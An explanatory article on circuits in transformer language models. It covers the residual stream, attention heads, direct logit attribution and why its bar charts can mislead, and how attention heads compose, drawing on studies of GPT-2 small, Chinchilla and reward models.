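# Circuits in language models: from ranking attention heads to explaining what they compute

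## What parts of a transformer can a circuit be made of?

A circuit is a set of connected parts inside a neural network, together with an account of how those parts produce one particular behaviour. The term comes from mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that studies a trained network's weights and internal activity to try to recover the algorithms it has learned. The network acquires these algorithms during training, which adjusts its millions or billions of weights until it predicts text well, so researchers have to work out afterwards what procedure the weights implement.

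Research on circuits in language models nearly always studies transformers, the architecture behind most current systems. Much of the detailed work concerns GPT-2 small, a small transformer that OpenAI released in 2019. It is far less capable than current models, but anyone can download it and examine every part. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how it continues a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the natural next word is "Mary". Finding which parts of the model produce that word requires knowing what parts a transformer has.

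### From text to scores

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. In GPT-2, the sentence about Mary and John becomes fourteen tokens, made up of thirteen words, each including any space before it, and a comma. The model stores a vector, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* shows that GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary and 768 numbers in each embedding. GPT-2 adds to each embedding a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text, so the computation starts from fourteen vectors of 768 numbers, one at each position.

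These vectors pass through twelve layers, each with an attention block followed by an MLP block (both explained below). After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at a position by another table, the unembedding matrix, to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the sum of the results. GPT-2 is a "decoder-only" transformer, so each position can draw on itself and earlier positions but not later ones. The model predicts the word after the sentence from the vector at the final "to".

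The *Exploratory Analysis Demo* for TransformerLens, a software library for this kind of research, shows the result on a similar sentence, with the names in the other order and a bottle of milk as the drink. "Mary" gets a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70%, while "John" gets 15.35 and 4.5%. The logit difference is the logit of the right token minus that of a chosen wrong one, which here is 2.74. Since $e^{2.74}$ is about 15, the model gives "Mary" about fifteen times the probability of "John".

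Measuring the gap, rather than the probability of "Mary" alone, isolates the choice between the two names. The probability also depends on whether the model continues with a name at all, and in the example the runners-up to "Mary" include "the", "them" and "his". Over 100,000 such prompts, Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56, yet the mean probability of the right name was only 49%. The gap also avoids a problem with single logits, which have no fixed meaning because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. In a difference, the constant cancels.

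### The residual stream

What happens to the fourteen vectors inside the layers is simpler than one might expect. No block replaces the vector at a position. It computes an output from the vectors it receives and adds that output on:

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attn}(x), \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{\text{mid}})$$

The residual stream is the running sum at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and layers can pass information to one another only through it. A component reads from the stream by projecting it through the component's input weights, and writes to the stream by adding its output vector.

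Because each component adds its output to the residual stream, what a component writes in layer 0 stays in the sum, and a component in layer 9 can read it directly. It can disappear only if a later component writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this, perhaps to free up space. The stream's individual coordinates have no special status, because rotating the whole 768-dimensional space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would give a model with identical behaviour. It therefore makes little sense to ask what coordinate 412 stands for, and the directions that components write and read are better candidates for meaning.

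Because the outputs are added together, we can also split the final score into contributions from each component. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and one MLP, which makes 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Leaving aside some constant bias terms, the stream at the final "to" is the sum of the starting embedding and these 156 components' outputs. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows that, because the unembedding is linear, the logits are also a sum with one term per component. Direct logit attribution computes these terms and is the usual source of bar charts of head contributions.

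Some recent architectures use more than one residual stream. *mHC* (2025) develops a design with several parallel streams, which learned matrices mix at each layer. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability methods assume one stream and so do not apply directly to such designs. GPT-2 and the other small models in which researchers have traced circuits by hand have a single stream.

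### Attention heads

Without attention, the vector at the final "to" would hold information only about the token "to" and its position. The model could predict which words tend to follow "to", but it couldn't use "Mary", which is twelve tokens back. Attention heads are the components that carry information between positions.

Each head in GPT-2 small has four weight matrices. Three of them shrink a 768-number vector $x_i$ to 64 numbers: $W_Q$ produces a query, $W_K$ a key and $W_V$ a value. To compute the output at a destination position $i$, the head takes the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at each source position $j$ up to and including $i$. Softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then averages the values using those weights, and the fourth matrix, $W_O$, expands the average back to 768 numbers, the size of the stream.

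That is the description one would follow to write efficient code. Elhage and colleagues rearrange it to make the structure easier to see. The score between positions $i$ and $j$ is $(W_Q x_i)^T (W_K x_j)$, which equals $x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j$, so the query and key matrices matter only through their product $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$. The value and output matrices likewise act one straight after the other, and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ can stand for both. With the vectors of all positions side by side as the columns of $x$, the whole head becomes

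$$A = \text{softmax}(x^T W_{QK}\, x), \qquad h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

In practice, the head also divides the scores by the square root of 64 and blocks attention to later positions. The grid of weights $A$ is the attention pattern. The QK matrix determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix determines what it copies from there.

Suppose that at the final "to" a head's attention scores are 3 for "Mary", 0 for each "John", and so low elsewhere that the other positions get almost no weight. Softmax gives weights of about 0.91 for "Mary" and 0.045 for each "John". The head writes 0.91 times $W_{OV} x_{\text{Mary}}$ into the residual stream at "to", plus small amounts from the two Johns. If $W_{OV}$ maps the vector at a name's position to one that the unembedding matrix turns into a high logit for the same name, the logit for "Mary" goes up.

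When a head "copies" from a source position, it moves a transformed version of the residual stream there, which by the middle of the model contains whatever earlier components have written to it. A head that attends to the second "John" may move the name, the information that the name has occurred before, or something about the clause. We cannot tell which from the attention pattern alone, a caution given in TransformerLens.

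The two operations can be separated by running the model once to record the attention patterns, then running it again with those patterns held fixed. In a model with only attention layers, and ignoring normalisation, the logits are then a linear function of the input tokens, so all the non-linearity is in the choice of where to attend. This separation also causes errors. Elhage and colleagues found one-layer models in which a head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The OV matrix receives only the source token, "keep", so it raises both "mind" and "bay" whether the present token is "in" or "at". The same head therefore also favours "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This error follows from the equation above, but would be hard to guess without looking inside the model.

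The twelve heads of one layer work side by side. Textbook descriptions obscure this, since they stack the results $r^1, r^2, \dots$ of all the heads into one long vector and multiply it by one large output matrix. But if one cuts that matrix into blocks, one block per head, the multiplication splits up:

$$\left[W_O^1,\; W_O^2,\; \dots\right] \begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ r^2 \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = W_O^1 r^1 + W_O^2 r^2 + \dots$$

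Each head adds its own output to the stream. All heads in a layer read the stream as it stood before any of them wrote, so none can read another's output. A head can depend only on heads in earlier layers, through what they added to the stream, which is called composition. This makes it reasonable to isolate, remove or swap a single head. Each head's matrices also restrict it to a 64-dimensional part of the 768-dimensional stream, so two heads can easily write to directions that do not overlap.

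### MLP layers and normalisation

An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, also called a feed-forward network, transforms the stream at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by an input matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by an output matrix: $W_{\text{out}}\, g(W_{\text{in}}\, x)$. The intermediate numbers, after the non-linear function, are the layer's neurons. There are typically four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, or 3,072 in GPT-2 small. One can think of each neuron as a detector that measures how well the stream matches one pattern and adds a fixed vector in proportion to the match.

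MLP layers have been harder to interpret than attention heads. Elhage and colleagues left them out of their small models, partly because they had made so little progress in understanding MLP layers, and called this a major weakness of the work. Circuits made only of attention heads partly reflect this difficulty, not just how the models work.

Layer normalisation rescales the vector that each block reads from the stream, leaving the stream itself unchanged. It shifts the vector so that its numbers average zero, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. The model normalises once more just before the unembedding. Every step is linear except the division, because the divisor depends on the whole vector and so on every component that has written to it. Researchers usually fix the divisor at its value from the actual run and fold the other steps into the neighbouring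 weights. This gives an exact breakdown of a completed run. In TransformerLens, for example, recomputing an average logit difference from the rescaled stream gives 3.552, the same as the model's own output. Removing a component, though, slightly changes the divisor and therefore every other contribution, so predictions made with a fixed divisor are approximate.

Newer models change these details. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), they typically encode position by modifying queries and keys inside the attention computation, instead of adding a position vector at the start, and many have an extra gating matrix in the MLP. Many also normalise without shifting the average to zero. They still have a residual stream and the split into QK and OV.

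### From parts to circuits

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea of a circuit for InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. It defined a circuit as a subgraph of the network, made up of features, such as "curve at this angle" or "wheel", and the weights that connect them. For example, one neuron responds to cars. Its incoming weights favour wheels in the lower part of its field of view and windows in the upper part, so one can roughly tell from the weights how it detects a car. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic extended this approach to transformer language models a year later.

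In InceptionV1, an edge of the graph is a weight between neurons in adjacent layers, whereas in a transformer, an edge means that one component reads what another wrote to the residual stream, possibly many layers earlier. GPT-2 small contains 9,504 pairs of heads in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other, not counting the MLP layers. Any of these pairs might matter for the sentence about Mary and John, but most presumably don't, so tracing a circuit means finding the few that do.

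Researchers differ on what a circuit's nodes should be. Wang and colleagues use whole components, usually one attention head at one token position. Olah and colleagues had earlier used features, meaning directions in the network's activations that stand for something describable. A 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, allows both. The architecture already defines the components, so researchers can agree on which head is which. But one component may do several unrelated jobs. Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that attention heads show the same mixing. A graph of heads can therefore identify the right parts without making clear what passes between them, which is the main argument for using features as nodes. However, researchers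 have to find the features first, and different methods can yield different sets. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) stresses that the circuit researchers discover depends on how they define the graph, which includes the choice of nodes.

With either kind of node, a subgraph alone only lists parts and connections. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into taking a system apart, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals. Finding a subgraph completes only the first step. The working definition of a circuit therefore includes both a subgraph of the model's computation that is responsible for some behaviour and a stated role for each part of it. The role must describe what the part does, not just say that it matters for a particular sentence. For example, "Head 9 in layer 9 attends from the last token to the name that occurred once, and copies that name to the output"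 describes a role, and an experiment could show it to be false.

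## What does a bar chart of head contributions show, and what does it leave out?

Each of GPT-2 small's logits is a sum with one term per component, so researchers can split the difference between the "Mary" and "John" logits into contributions from each component and plot them as bars. They usually use this method, called direct logit attribution, early in a circuit study. It shows which heads directly raise or lower the difference, but not why they do so.

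### How to compute a bar

Let $x$ be the residual stream at the final "to" after the last layer. Ignoring bias terms, $x$ is the sum of the starting embedding $w_0$ and the outputs $w_1, \dots, w_{156}$ of the heads and MLP layers at that position. The model normalises $x$ and takes the dot product of the result with each token's unembedding vector to get that token's logit. The "Mary" and "John" logits use the same normalised $x$, so the gap between them is its dot product with $u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}$.

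Every step of the normalisation is linear except the division by the standard deviation $\sigma$, so one can apply the other steps to the difference vector instead of to $x$: multiply each coordinate of $u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}$ by the learned scale, then subtract the average of the results. Call the adjusted vector $d$. Then

$$\text{logit difference} = \frac{d \cdot x}{\sigma} + k = \frac{d \cdot w_0}{\sigma} + \frac{d \cdot w_1}{\sigma} + \dots + \frac{d \cdot w_{156}}{\sigma} + k$$

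where $k$ comes from the learned offset and is the same for every prompt that compares these two names.

If $\sigma$ is fixed at its value from the actual run, the terms add up to the model's logit difference. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes fixing $\sigma$ this way as widely used. Each term is one bar, which is positive if the component's output favours "Mary" over "John" and negative if it favours "John".

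Suppose that $\sigma$ is 10, that $k$ is zero, and that only five terms differ from zero:

| Component | $d \cdot w$ | Bar |
|---|---|---|
| Head P | 30 | +3.0 |
| Head Q | 12 | +1.2 |
| Head R | −20 | −2.0 |
| An MLP layer | 3 | +0.3 |
| Starting embedding | 5 | +0.5 |
| Sum | 30 | +3.0 |

The logit difference is 3.0, which makes "Mary", the right answer, about twenty times as likely as "John". Head R lowers the logit difference by 2.0, and the other four bars add up to 5.0.

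Removing head R would not give exactly 5.0, because the divisor would change too. If $\sigma$ fell from 10 to 9, the remaining 50 would give a logit difference of about 5.6, so head R lowers the difference by about 2.6, not the 2.0 shown on the chart. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error for the heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 stretches of text. They subtracted each head's output from the final stream, recomputed the normalisation, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the head's bar. On average, the two differed by 49% of the size of the real change. The error fell to zero in a version of the model they had retrained to use fixed divisors.

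That figure probably overstates the problem for charts of logit differences, because Baroni and colleagues scored single logits, which can be very large in magnitude in GPT-2. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) gives −77.8 as the typical logit of GPT-2's predicted token. A 1% change in the divisor would shift such a logit by roughly 0.8, but a logit difference of 3 by only about 0.03. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, also found the approximation tolerable. They checked their projected scores against path patching, which here alters only a component's direct route to the output while the model normalises as usual. The results differed only in magnitude.

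Adding the bars up layer by layer gives something close to the logit lens. This method takes the residual stream after a middle layer, applies the final normalisation and unembedding as if the model ended there, and lists the tokens with the highest logits. In GPT-2, the lists from early layers are often odd, while those from later layers move towards the final prediction. But Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, could not get plausible predictions this way from BLOOM or GPT-Neo. They also warn that a model may represent the same feature differently at different layers.

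The bars for early components have the same problem. A bar compares what a component writes with the directions that the unembedding reads, but a head in layer 3 may write in directions that only a head in layer 5 reads. Oskin tested how well such scores describe connections between components in the middle of a model. When he scored the writing component through the unembedding and the reading component in its own layer's terms, the two scores were uncorrelated (−0.02). Scoring both in the reading layer's terms raised the correlation to 0.28.

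### Two models with the same bars

Two hypothetical models, A and B, both continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Each has an early head that, at the final "to", attends equally to the three names and writes a tally of two parts John and one part Mary. The head writes this tally in directions perpendicular to $d$, so its bar is zero. The only other component that matters in each model is a later head that copies a name to the output and has a bar of 3.0.

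The models differ only in the copying head's QK matrix. In model A, the matrix uses the tally to lower each name's attention score in proportion to that name's share. John has the larger share, so the head attends to "Mary". In model B, the matrix does not use the tally and gives the highest score to whichever name comes first in the text, which is also "Mary". Suppose the copying head puts practically all of its attention on "Mary" in both models. Every component then writes the same vector in both, so the bar charts are identical, and so are the attention patterns.

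Swapping the first two names gives "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The tally is still two for John and one for Mary, so model A still answers "Mary". In model B, the copying head now attends to the first "John". Its bar changes from 3.0 to −3.0, and the model answers "John".

A ranking of contributions correctly puts the copying head at the top in both models. But it doesn't show whether that head avoids the repeated name or copies the first name, which would give different answers for the swapped sentence. To tell which it does, we need to know what its attention depends on, and in model A that is a head with no bar in the chart.

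A second chart, made from the swapped sentence, would show that the models differ, but it would not reveal the tally head's role, because that head's bar is zero on both sentences. Deleting the head would reveal its role. Model A's copying head could no longer distinguish the repeated name from the other one, while model B would work as before.

### Effects that pass through other components

The bars measure direct effects, apart from the error introduced by the fixed divisor. A component's direct effect is what its own write adds to the output when later components' writes stay the same. Its total effect also includes the changes it causes in those later writes. The tally head in model A has no direct effect on the answer but a large total effect.

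In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 64 heads per layer, answers multiple-choice questions by outputting the letter A, B, C or D. For each head and MLP layer, they took the direct contribution to the correct letter's logit, subtracted the average contribution to all four letters' logits, and averaged the result over 128 questions. Of the 5,200 heads and MLP layers, 45 (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect.

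Lieberum and colleagues then measured total effects for these 45 components. For each component, they ran the model on one question, inserted the component's output from another question, and recorded the change in the logit of the other question's correct letter. The total effects matched the direct effects "only somewhat". The two components with the largest bars had much smaller total effects, and they had no satisfying explanation for this. They suggest that later layers might weaken logits that are too strong, but mixing activations from two questions or fixing the divisor might also have distorted the comparison.

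Head 18 in layer 24, by contrast, had a small bar but a very large total effect. It attends from the last token to the text of the correct answer and writes information from that text into the stream at the last token. Several later heads use this information to form their queries, attend to the matching letter, and copy that letter to the output. Almost all of head 18's effect passes through these later heads, and its role for them is roughly that of the tally head for the copying head in model A.

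This head was in the comparison only because its small bar was still large enough to put it among the 45. A head with no bar would have been left out, even if the answer depended heavily on it. Using total effects would not have easily solved this problem, because they varied widely from question to question. Some components had a median total effect of zero but a substantial effect on particular questions, and nearly all 45 had a negative total effect when the correct answer was B. Lieberum and colleagues considered using total effects to filter their list but decided against it.

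Scoring each component by removing it is not enough to find a circuit either. Van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, studied a transformer for symbolic regression, which takes numerical data and outputs a formula that fits them. They too use the name "direct logit attribution", but their score measures a total effect, the change in the logit when they replace one component's output with a substitute value and let the rest of the model run. They ranked the components by this score, replaced every component's output with its average, and then restored the components one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked.

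For the token "sin", restoring the first 50 components brought no improvement, and the model needed almost all of its components to perform well again. Yet a search over whole sets of components had found 57 that were enough to put "sin" among the model's top three predictions every time. A likely reason is that the value of restoring one component depends on which others are already running. For example, a head that copies information is useless while the head that supplies it is switched off. The result counts against the general idea that one can assemble a circuit by taking the components with the highest individual scores. Van Breda and Acar present it as a failure of direct logit attribution, but they did not use projections, so it is not direct evidence against the bars.

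Oskin ran a similar comparison using projections as the scores. He looked for small sets of components that still produced the model's predicted token when he set all other components at that position to zero. A search that tracked which components fed into which others found such sets for 115 predictions, with a median size of eight. The same number of components from the top of the contribution ranking reproduced the prediction in only 7% of cases.

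### Bars that cancel

Negative bars cause a different kind of trouble, because a large positive bar may be matched by negative ones elsewhere on the chart. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in gelu-4l, a small language model with four layers and eight heads per layer. Elhage and colleagues had suspected that some components erase what earlier ones wrote. Janiak and colleagues tested this by following the output $b$ of one head in layer 0 through the model. At each later point they took the stream $a$ and computed

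$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

which is 1 if the head's output is fully present in the stream and 0 if none of it remains.

The ratio stayed close to 1 until the end of layer 1 and dropped to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of the earlier head's output. To check that these six heads were responding to that output, Janiak and colleagues subtracted it from the input to the heads' value matrices. The ratio after the layer 2 heads was then 0.91, so most of the erasing had stopped.

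Both the early head and the erasing heads can look important on a bar chart. Across many predictions, their contributions to the logit difference had a correlation of −0.70, and the erasing heads canceled on average about 61% of what the early head seemed to contribute. Anyone who looked only at the early head's bar would therefore badly overestimate its role.

Janiak and colleagues then wrote four prompts that exploit this. In one of them, "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model's logit for "bottom" is 1.07 higher than its logit for "top", and the early head has a large bar in favour of "bottom". When they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, 300 times, its bar stayed about the same. The head writes a vector that happens to favour "bottom" whatever the text is about, so its large bar is not evidence that it computes which word completes the contrast. Four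 other heads also had large bars, but theirs changed a great deal when their input did.

The chart's arithmetic is correct even here, since the erasing heads have bars too and all the bars add up to 1.07. The error is in reading one bar as that component's contribution to solving the task. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers. A head that always favours "bottom" helps when "bottom" is right and hurts when "top" is right, so its average bar shrinks towards zero. They also recommend checking bars against activation patching, which replaces a component's output with one from another prompt. Their evidence comes from one head in one small model, so it shows that erasure can mislead but not how often.

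Cancellation also affects claims about how many components a prediction depends on. In the five-bar example above, the net total is 3.0, and head P alone covers 90% of it. If we ignore the signs, the bars add up to 7.0, and it takes four of them to reach 90%. One could therefore read a circuit of either one head or four from the same chart, depending on whether the total includes the signs.

With thousands of components the gap becomes enormous. Oskin counted at a finer level than whole heads, treating each MLP neuron and each of a head's 64 output channels as a separate component. This gives 46,080 components for a model of GPT-2 small's size. He ranked them by their contribution to the predicted token's logit and counted how many it took to reach 90% of the total, first with signs and then without:

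| Model | Components for 90% of the net total | Components for 90% of the absolute total |
|---|---|---|
| Oskin's own model, built like GPT-2 small | 53 | 23,971 |
| GPT-2 small | 81 | 21,390 |
| Mistral 7B | 330 | 194,783 |

In Oskin's own model, the contributions against the predicted token were twenty times as large as the net total, and the median across eighteen models was seven times. He argues that the net count is the right one, because most of the opposing contributions are a by-product of moving and organising information in the stream. Removing the top-ranked components changed the prediction far more often than removing the same number at random, which supports his argument. But the net count is small only because the thousands of other contributions largely cancel one another, and they cancel only while their components keep running as before. When Oskin removed the top-ranked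 components, the predicted token's logit fell by only 42% to 50% of the sum of their contributions, because the remaining components computed something different. His 53 components account for nearly all of the net total, but that doesn't show that the model could do without the rest.

Counts also depend on what is treated as one component. Oskin's count falls from 53 to 24 when each attention head is a single component. A chart of whole heads can't show any cancellation inside a head, because each bar is already the sum of 64 contributions from within that head.

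### Why late layers look important

In GPT-2, the last MLP layer can affect the prediction only directly, so its bar captures its entire effect apart from the change in the final layer norm's divisor. Every other component can also act through later ones, including the heads in the last layer, which can act through the MLP that follows them. The bars leave out this indirect influence, which may be most of an early component's effect, so bar charts tend to understate the influence of early layers relative to late ones.

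Oskin estimated the size of this bias in his own model. The later half of the layers received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half. But removing the later half's 16 top-ranked components changed 32% of predictions, and removing the earlier half's top 16 changed 29%. He notes that other models do not always show this pattern.

In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) found a sharper contrast in two reward models. A reward model gives a text a single quality score, which developers use in place of human preferences when they train a language model. This score is also a sum of contributions from the model's components, so the same kind of bar chart can show it. In both models, the last MLP layer had one of the ten largest bars for at least 192 of every 200 pairs of answers.

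Nadaf then swapped each component's output between a better and a worse answer and measured the change in the score. For one pair, the last MLP layer had the largest bar, at 5.60, but swapping the first MLP layer's output had the largest effect, at 30.31. Across all 64 attention blocks and MLP layers, the rank correlation between bar size and swap effect averaged −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other, so on this evidence a large bar did not predict a large effect.

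Those correlations use only three pairs of answers per model, so their exact values mean little. The swaps are also biased in favour of early layers. Nadaf replaced each component's output at every position in the text, and doing this to the first MLP layer changes much of the information about which words the text contains, so we should expect the score to change. A large effect shows that later components depend on the early layer's output, not that the early layer does anything specific to judging answers.

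### What the bars are good for

The bars exactly describe the last step of the computation, in which the unembedding turns the sum of all the writes into scores. They are also quick to compute, because one run of the model provides all of them. Nadaf reports that computing the bars for one pair of answers takes about 10 seconds, compared with about 30 minutes for swapping every component in turn.

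Bar charts of head contributions are most useful as a place to start tracing. When Lieberum and colleagues inserted the outputs of all 45 components from a run on one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the first question's answer. This showed that the chart included the final stage of the circuit, but it did not explain how that stage worked. They then looked at where the 32 heads attended, picked out those that attended to the correct letter, and tested which earlier components changed that attention. The role of head 18 in layer 24 became clear only after these steps.

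The same procedure would work on model A. It would start with the copying head, which has the only large bar in the chart. Tracing which earlier writes that head's query depends on would then lead to the tally head.

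## How can one attention head read what an earlier head wrote?

Model A's tally head influenced the answer only through the copying head's query. A later head can read what an earlier head wrote through any of its three input matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. Elhage and colleagues call these three cases query, key and value composition.

Suppose head $a$ is in an earlier layer than head $b$. Head $a$ averages some values into a vector $r$ of 64 numbers and adds $W_O^a r$ to the stream at some position. When head $b$ computes a key at that position, it multiplies the whole stream by $W_K^b$. Because the stream is a sum, and ignoring normalisation, head $a$ contributes $W_K^b W_O^a r$ to the key. The product $W_K^b W_O^a$ is a 64-by-64 matrix of virtual weights, which act like direct connections from each number in $r$ to each number in the key. The products $W_Q^b W_O^a$ and $W_V^b W_O^a$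 do the same for queries and values.

### Query, key and value composition

Query composition happens at the destination position, where the later head adds its output. In model A, the tally of names at the final "to" becomes part of the copying head's query, which could otherwise depend only on the word "to" and its position. Query composition therefore lets other words in the text influence what the later head attends to.

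Key composition takes place at the source positions, the ones a head might attend to. Suppose that in the sentence "Anna had a red key and a blue key", an early head attends from each noun to the adjective before it and copies the adjective. The two "key" tokens start with the same embedding, so without this copying a later head could distinguish them only by position. Once the early head has written "red" at the first and "blue" at the second, a later head whose query matches blue things can attend to the second. Key composition thus lets a model find a word by its context. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, were its first known use.

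In value composition, the later head also reads the earlier head's output at the source position, but this output affects what the later head copies. If the later head attends to the second "key", it can carry "blue" to the end of the sentence along with the noun, even though it never attends to "blue" itself. The information travels in two steps, from "blue" to "key" and then from "key" to the end.

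GPT-2 small contains all three kinds, and *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) takes an example of each from earlier circuit research. Heads that attend to the previous token supply the keys of induction heads. In the circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John, a head that detects repeated names (layer 3, head 0) supplies values to a second head (layer 7, head 9). The second head supplies the query of a third (layer 9, head 9), which copies a name.

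Queries and keys affect a head only through its attention pattern, so query and key composition change where the head attends. Value composition does not change the pattern. It chains two copying operations into one, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. This virtual head has its own attention pattern, $A^b A^a$, and its own OV matrix, $W_{OV}^b W_{OV}^a$. If head $b$ puts 0.8 of its attention on the second "key", and head $a$ at that position puts 0.9 on "blue", the virtual head attends to "blue" with a weight of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 by this route. The matrix product sums the routes through all intermediate positions.

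A virtual head could do things that neither of its two component heads does alone. If one head attends to the previous clause and another to the subject of a clause, their virtual head would attend to the subject of the previous clause. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend one token back but none that attend two tokens back, and suggest that pairs of one-token-back heads may already do this. Query and key composition do not reduce to a single head in this way, because the softmax lies between the earlier head's output and the later head's.

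### The model as a sum of paths

In a model with two attention layers and no MLP layers, one can write out every route from the input tokens to the logits. Let $x$ hold the starting embeddings as columns, let $a$ range over the heads in the first layer and $b$ over those in the second, and let $W_U$ be the unembedding matrix. Ignoring normalisation and biases, the stream after the first layer is

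$$x' = x + \sum_a W_{OV}^a\, x\, (A^a)^T$$

The second layer's heads read $x'$ and add their own outputs. Substituting the expression for $x'$ and multiplying out gives the logits as

$$W_U x \;+\; \sum_a W_U W_{OV}^a\, x (A^a)^T \;+\; \sum_b W_U W_{OV}^b\, x (A^b)^T \;+\; \sum_{a,b} W_U W_{OV}^b W_{OV}^a\, x (A^b A^a)^T$$

With twelve heads in each layer, this is a sum of 169 paths. One is the direct path, $W_U x$, which takes a token's embedding straight to the unembedding. It can reflect only which words tend to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Another 24 paths go through a single head, and the other 144 go through the virtual heads, which are pairs of heads with one in each layer.

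Elhage and colleagues measured how much each group of paths matters. They ran their two-layer model once to record all the attention patterns, then held those patterns fixed in every later run. In the second run, they saved each head's output but added zero to the stream in its place, leaving only the direct path. In the third, they added the saved outputs to the stream, which included the single-head paths, and saved the heads' new outputs. Adding those in a fourth run included the paths through pairs of heads. Each group's contribution is the fall in the model's prediction error when that group is included. The pairs contributed little, so they concentrated on single heads, mainly those in the second layer.

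They had no such measurement for larger models, where they thought virtual heads might matter much more. Every pair of heads from different layers of GPT-2 small is a possible virtual head, and chains of three heads add another 380,160. Using an ordinary head can also waste capacity, because it has room to copy 64 numbers from wherever it attends, while information like the tense of a passage may need only one or two.

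### The second layer's attention scores

The expansion of the logits takes the second layer's attention patterns as given. If a first-layer head acts only by changing those patterns, its influence is part of $A^b$, and the small contribution of the pairs does not measure it. Finding that influence requires expanding the attention scores too.

Head $b$'s score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$ is $(x'_i)^T W_{QK}^b\, x'_j$. Each $x'$ is a starting embedding plus whatever the first-layer heads wrote at that position. Write $o_i^a$ for what head $a$ wrote at position $i$. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, give the expansion in full, and for a single pair of positions it becomes

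$$\underbrace{x_i^T W_{QK}^b x_j}_{\text{no composition}} + \underbrace{\sum_a (o_i^a)^T W_{QK}^b x_j}_{\text{query}} + \underbrace{\sum_a x_i^T W_{QK}^b\, o_j^a}_{\text{key}} + \underbrace{\sum_{a,a'} (o_i^a)^T W_{QK}^b\, o_j^{a'}}_{\text{query and key}}$$

The term without composition compares the two words themselves, as in a one-layer model. It gives both "key" tokens in the sentence about Anna the same score, apart from any effect of position. The key terms can separate them. Since $o_j^a = \sum_k A_{jk}^a W_{OV}^a x_k$, each key term equals

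$$\sum_k A_{jk}^a\; x_i^T\, W_{QK}^b W_{OV}^a\, x_k$$

The score for attending to position $j$ now depends on the words at the other positions $k$ from which head $a$ copied information to $j$. For the second "key", the relevant word is "blue". In the terms with both kinds of composition, the model compares information copied to $i$ with information copied to $j$, so the score can depend on words that are at neither $i$ nor $j$.

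MLP layers limit this method. One can still split an MLP layer's input by which component wrote each part. But the layer applies a non-linear function to the sum of those parts, which generally gives a different result from applying the function to each part and adding the results. The layer's output therefore doesn't split into a separate term for each path.

### Measuring composition from the weights

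The matrices in the expansions suggest a way to look for connections without running the model. If $W_{QK}^b W_{OV}^a$ is close to zero, head $b$'s keys cannot pick up much of what head $a$ writes. Elhage and colleagues measure the size of such a product by its Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all its squared entries. Dividing by the norms of the two matrices gives the composition score. For key composition it is

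$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^b\, W_{OV}^a \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^b \rVert_F\; \lVert W_{OV}^a \rVert_F}$$

For query composition, the transpose of $W_{QK}^b$ takes its place, and for value composition $W_{OV}^b$ does. The score always lies between 0 and 1.

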